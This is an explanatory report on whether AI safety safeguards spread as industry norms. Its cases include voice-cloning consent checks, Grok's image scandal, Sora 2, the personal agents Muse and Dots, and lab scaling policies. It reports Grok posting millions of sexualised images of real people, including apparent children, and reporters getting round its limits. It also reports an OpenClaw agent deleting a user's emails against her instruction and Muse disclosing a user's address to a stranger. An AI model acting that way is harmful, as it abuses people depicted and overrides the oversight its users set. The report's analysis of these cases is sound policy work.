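| Descript | Speaker reads a consent statement aloud |
| Resemble AI | Speaker records the sample live |

The stricter consent checks were harder to defeat, though still imperfect. Several companies charge similar prices for similar voice-cloning tools, so comparing their sales should show whether a consent check drives away customers. The audit did not measure sales, however, so it establishes only that a real check had not become an industry norm. Customers see the check as soon as they use the tool, so the lack of a norm can't be explained by customers being unable to tell which tools have one. The check usually benefits someone other than the customer, namely the person whose voice the customer wants to copy.

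A laboratory can rarely withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that anyone could download. Within weeks it found that people were misusing the model and removed the code, but copies remained online.

### Grok's image tools

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the most important test of launching with fewer safeguards than rivals. It is built into X, Musk's social network. When Grok gained an image generator in August 2024, users quickly made realistic pictures of politicians that ChatGPT would have refused to make. In August 2025 xAI added a video tool with a "spicy" mode. A journalist at The Verge tried it and got a video of a topless Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

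In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under her picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* used a narrower count and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center's count included many pictures of people in swimwear, and the Center could not always tell real people from invented ones. Even the lower figure is far too high to attribute to a few users exploiting a gap in the rules.

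xAI added restrictions in stages:

1. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Free users could still edit pictures elsewhere, including in the separate Grok app.
2. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok on the network from editing real people into revealing clothes, for subscribers as well.
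3. It also said it would block such requests by location where they were illegal.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on January 16, and the European Commission opened an investigation on January 26. Britain also brought into force a law making it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent. These governments acted within weeks, but customers had little reason to object because the harm fell on other people.

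The new limits had gaps. Later in January, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests and 29 of a further 43. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. This is the best evidence that Grok's rivals already had stronger safeguards. Those safeguards were also incomplete, since *Wired* had reported in December that users were getting Gemini and ChatGPT to put women in bikinis.

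Grok did not lose its American audience during the scandal. The analytics company Apptopia, in figures that Reuters published in February, gave these shares of US use:

| Chatbot | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemini | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| Grok | 1.9% | 17.8% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to compare only these three services. About three-quarters of Grok's gain over the year came before the month of the scandal, because it had already reached 14% in December. Gemini gained 12.1 percentage points while refusing the requests that Grok accepted, so a chatbot could grow quickly without accepting them.

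Grok's other advantages make it impossible to attribute the remaining gain to weak safeguards. X promoted it to hundreds of millions of people, much of it was free, and news coverage of the scandal publicized it. A more useful measure, which xAI could take from its own records, would be how many people stopped using Grok's image tools on X after January 14 and whether they also stopped using the chatbot.

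Grok's earlier reputation for loose limits did not deter investors either. On January 6, while the images were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had presumably agreed to most of the deal before the scandal, so the deal doesn't show whether the scandal itself would have deterred them.

OpenAI, by contrast, shelved its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults who had verified their age. It had announced the plan in October 2025 for launch that December, then postponed the launch to early 2026 before shelving it. Any pressure from Grok's growth to compete on sexual material did not outweigh OpenAI's other concerns.

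### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Anyone who wanted to appear in videos first recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which OpenAI called a cameo. They chose who could use their likeness and could delete any video they appeared in. Downloaded videos carried a moving visible watermark and hidden data about their origin. Grok's video tool had no comparable consent check, and Google's Veo 3, launched in May, relied mainly on an invisible watermark.

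The safeguards left many people unprotected. Users could depict dead public figures without a cameo recording. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October at his estate's request, after users had made disrespectful ones. Living actors could also appear in videos without their consent, and OpenAI strengthened its protections after Bryan Cranston and the actors' union complained. It also changed its approach to copyright within days of the launch, promising studios more control over whether people could use their characters. The watermark offered limited protection because websites for removing it appeared within a week.

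The app still grew rapidly at first. It passed a million downloads in under five days, although it required an invitation and was available only on iPhones in the United States and Canada. According to Appfigures, another analytics company, downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million in February 2026. On March 24 OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

Stricter copyright rules may have contributed to Sora 2's failure, because many early users came to make videos of famous characters. But downloads peaked the month after OpenAI changed those rules. The Android version launched around the time of that peak, which could have hidden a loss of interest among iPhone users. The novelty was also wearing off, and video required far more computing power than text, which OpenAI wanted to use for coding and business products. Sora 2 is therefore weak evidence that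 consent checks drive users away. It does show that a safeguard can disappear when its product fails for other reasons, leaving the market to competitors with different rules.

### Personal agents in 2026

A personal agent can read email, fill in forms or buy things for its user, so its mistakes can cost the user money or reveal private information. Futurism reported that OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, needed confirmation for important tasks, which partly defeated the purpose of leaving them to an agent. OpenAI told Sherwood News that Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked permission for online purchases and refused high-risk tasks such as banking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to newer products.

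OpenClaw showed that many people wanted an agent with fewer limits. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as free, open-source software in November 2025. In early 2026, its documentation included a warning that no setup was perfectly secure. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and OpenClaw continued as an independent open-source project. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later.

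| | OpenClaw | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2025 | September 8, 2026 | September 29, 2026 |
| Where it works | Usually the owner's own computer | A separate virtual computer for each user | A separate cloud computer for each agent |
| Purchases | The owner decides what needs approval | User approves each one | User approves each one |
| Other actions | Full access to the computer by default when the owner gives instructions | A separate system asks before consequential actions | A separate check before the agent acts |
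| Price at launch | Free, but owners usually pay for the AI model | Free, or $20 or $100 a month | Included in some of the more expensive ChatGPT plans |

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, has a separate permission system called Sentinel. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) explains that Sentinel distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things and sets time limits on both. Meta also says it stores passwords and card details where Muse cannot see them. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) adds that users have to approve every purchase, even after connecting a shop and saving a card. OpenAI's agents, called dots, can do unrequested research only with tools that cannot send messages or change anything in the user's apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).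 Users can also set their own rules for what a dot may do, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules.

A separate permission system is safer than an instruction to an AI agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without her approval. It started deleting them anyway, and she ran to her computer to stop it. Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed a long record of its work to save space. A separate permission system would still have worked, because it would not have depended on the agent retaining her instruction.

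Muse and Dots have much the same safeguard for purchases, and no US law specifically requires it of AI agents. Under the case test, confirmation before a purchase looks like an emerging industry norm. It protects customers' money, and customers can see it working. Companies also benefit, because a clear record of approval helps them in payment disputes.

It is harder to agree on which actions besides purchases need approval. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person there. A purchase has an obvious point at which to ask for approval, but an agent can reveal an address in the middle of an ordinary message. Signing in to websites raises a similar problem because one approval can cover many later actions the user had not considered. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026)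 notes that the user approves a login once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

Muse soon became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, according to Azhar's *Your agent, whose interests?* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about 230,000 a day, though it doesn't measure how many people would trust the agent with a credit card.

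Price and distribution explain Muse's early advantage over Dots better than safeguards do. Muse had a free version, and people could message it through WhatsApp instead of its own app (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Dots were at first available only on a few paid plans. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), but most subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan had to wait. On December 2, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. If use of Dots then jumps, the cause will be wider access, because the approval rules for purchases have not loosened.

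By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is only a bookmark, and installing OpenClaw took more technical skill than opening an app. Its early success shows that some enthusiasts will accept considerable risk for a more capable agent. Muse's much larger audience suggests that most people prefer an agent that is easy to start using, but it is little evidence of whether they would also prefer one that never asked before spending money.

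Amazon blocked the AI agent Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. An agent that identifies itself honestly is easier to block, so a careful company whose agent does this could be at a disadvantage in the market. Retailers may also have commercial reasons to block agents, since an agent that compares prices elsewhere does not see their advertisements.

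OpenAI strengthened its purchase check in November when it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay. Users review the order and confirm it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check, and the agent never receives the card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet to require "a security check for every purchase". But OpenAI already plans to relax that rule by letting users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, categories or time (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

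No regulator has set common limits for these purchases. The UK's data protection regulator announced voluntary monitoring of Muse on November 24 and of Dots on December 2, in almost the same words. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* (2026) describes the scheme as lighter than it sounds. Either company could therefore make its agent more convenient by asking for approval less often, and the other would have to decide whether to follow. To isolate the safeguard's effect, OpenAI could offer advance approval to a random group of subscribers at the same price, then compare their use of the agent, disputed payments and cancellations with those of other subscribers.

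## Voluntary safety policies at AI laboratories

Some AI laboratories have promised not to release a model, or even finish training it, until they have protections against its most dangerous uses. They published these promises in dated documents, so readers can trace how the promises spread from one company to its rivals and into law, and where companies later weakened them.

### Anthropic's if-then policy

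Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, and says it was the first major AI company to publish one. Anthropic (2023) credits the idea to outside researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, who were already developing such a framework. The policy covers catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

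Under Anthropic's policy, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have matching safeguards in place before it continues. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and put its own at level 2, for models that showed only early signs of danger. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and run without human help.

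Anthropic promised that, before training a level 3 model, it would have security in place that criminals would be unlikely to break. It also promised to have leading experts try to get dangerous help from the model before release, and to release it only if they failed. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic planned to test a model after each fourfold increase in its effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as extra computing. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model just below the warning point at one test would therefore be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next.

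Anthropic refused to lower a model's safety level just because other companies' models already posed the same risk. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

A safeguard like this should spread slowly, because most of its benefit goes to people other than the customer. But a promise about future models requires almost nothing of a company on the day it makes one, which may be why rivals quickly made similar promises.

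### What rivals copied

OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company also agreed to define the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

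METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies. Only ten of them were among the original 16 signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), although the deadline had passed in early 2025. Among the rest were Mistral, IBM and Samsung. The policies also differed in content:

| Element | Policies that have it | Companies without it |
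|---|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of released models | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

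The companies most often copied safeguards against model theft, which they would probably have wanted anyway because a stolen model is a commercial loss. Fewer copied the promise to stop, which could be the most expensive to keep. The companies also disagreed about which dangers to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the risks in its framework, while Google DeepMind still tests for harmful manipulation.

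Some of this was direct imitation. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and credits Meta for ideas about which risks to track. But the companies also shared outside advisers, and governments were asking all of them for commitments. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged the others to write their own, which is plausible, but nobody can say how many would have done so without it.

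### What became law

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, made part of this industry norm a legal minimum. Large developers of the most advanced models must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how they set their capability thresholds. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the state can seek civil penalties. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

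SB 53 leaves each company to choose its own thresholds and does not require any company to pause. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They should proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

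A law that makes companies keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have written legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. This separation may let a company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty for missing them, but the most demanding promises may remain voluntary as a result.

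### Clauses that depend on rivals

The companies also came to share an exception. Anthropic widened its emergency clause in October 2024, and within six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their own safeguards depend partly on what others did:

| Date | Company | How competitors affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | They are no excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
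| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the framework "may depend" on others adopting similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It promises some stronger safeguards only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors have them |

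OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to change its safeguard requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit what its own precautions could achieve. It would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

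Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected the reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said its decisions were governed by "competitive pressure—not safety". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change, which reduced testing of customised models, but was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

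The conditions make the clause narrower than Marcus suggests, but some are stronger than others. The requirement to stay more protective than a rival is easy to meet if the rival releases a model with almost no safeguards. The main restraint is OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk will not rise.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that if equally capable models are already available with few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

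### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is thus the collective action problem from the economic models.

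Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards, which it had introduced in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but gave up promises about later levels. It might have been unable to keep some of these promises alone, since the security research group RAND had found that stopping the most capable government hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic also said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

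The new policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

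The second commitment no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If other laboratories adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others to act, even if all of them preferred stronger safeguards. The third commitment needs only one company to act first, so it could help a cheap safeguard become an industry norm. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July but kept the appendix on competitors.

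Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken, and they welcome the new public risk reports. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, had already argued that the policy never strictly required a pause.

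Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it did not say that being careful had lost it customers. The revision is therefore evidence that expecting a market disadvantage can lead a company to weaken a safeguard, but it does not show how large the disadvantage would have been.

### The Pentagon dispute

A dispute over different safeguards, Anthropic's limits on how customers may use Claude, came to a head the same week and produced some commercial evidence. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose.

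On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. In court filings, Anthropic's executives said the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. One business partner had already switched to a competitor, which the executives said cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses because it was asking the courts for urgent help.

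Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States on February 28. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% on February 28. It also estimated that removals of ChatGPT roughly quadrupled on February 28, just after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The dispute had drawn front-page coverage to a safeguard that buyers normally can't see, so the surge fits the hidden-quality model, in which buyers reward a safeguard once they know about it. But the publicity alone would have attracted some users, and Anthropic had advertised at the Super Bowl three weeks earlier. A free download earns a company far less than a business contract. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, so consumers were choosing between two companies that both claimed to have safeguards.

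The courts gave mixed interim rulings. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation made under another law. Most of the threatened loss came from a single powerful customer that could also pressure other buyers, so the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would do.

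### Proposals for shared limits

By September 2026 the leading laboratories were calling for more outside oversight and slower development. Mills (2026) contrasts those calls with the companies' financial incentives in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and investors would expect steadily better models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the companies should stop using their computing power to improve their models.

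The companies want outside evaluators to check their models. Mills reports that some people distrust these evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders. Trump has said he will not slow AI down, so the companies can't count on the federal government to impose a common limit.

Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that US authorities might treat some safety agreements between laboratories as illegal restrictions on output. An agreed pause is an obvious example of an agreement at risk, because competitors that jointly hold back a product can also keep its price high. Felstead recommends clearer guidance and legal protection for genuine safety work.

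Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, sees that kind of protection as the danger. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published on September 13, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the large laboratories' plan "a cartel by any other name". His main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the US financial regulator gave three rating firms official status without publishing criteria for others to join them. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage investments behind the 2008 financial crisis.

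Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies making these proposals. Cohere also signed the Seoul commitments, yet METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting in Cohere's framework. But the risk in the credit-rating example is real. If a few laboratories choose and pay the approved evaluators, newcomers may struggle to qualify and the evaluators may be reluctant to fail their best customers.

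Anthropic's February policy recommended that third parties decide which developers must prove their models safe, and that they avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller companies. SB 53 similarly limits its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Whether a shared limit protects the leaders depends on its design. A cap on the most capable models would at first bind only the leading laboratories and give companies like Cohere time to catch up. The leaders would gain more if the agreement also required expensive safeguards that they had already built, or let them decide whose safety tests counted.
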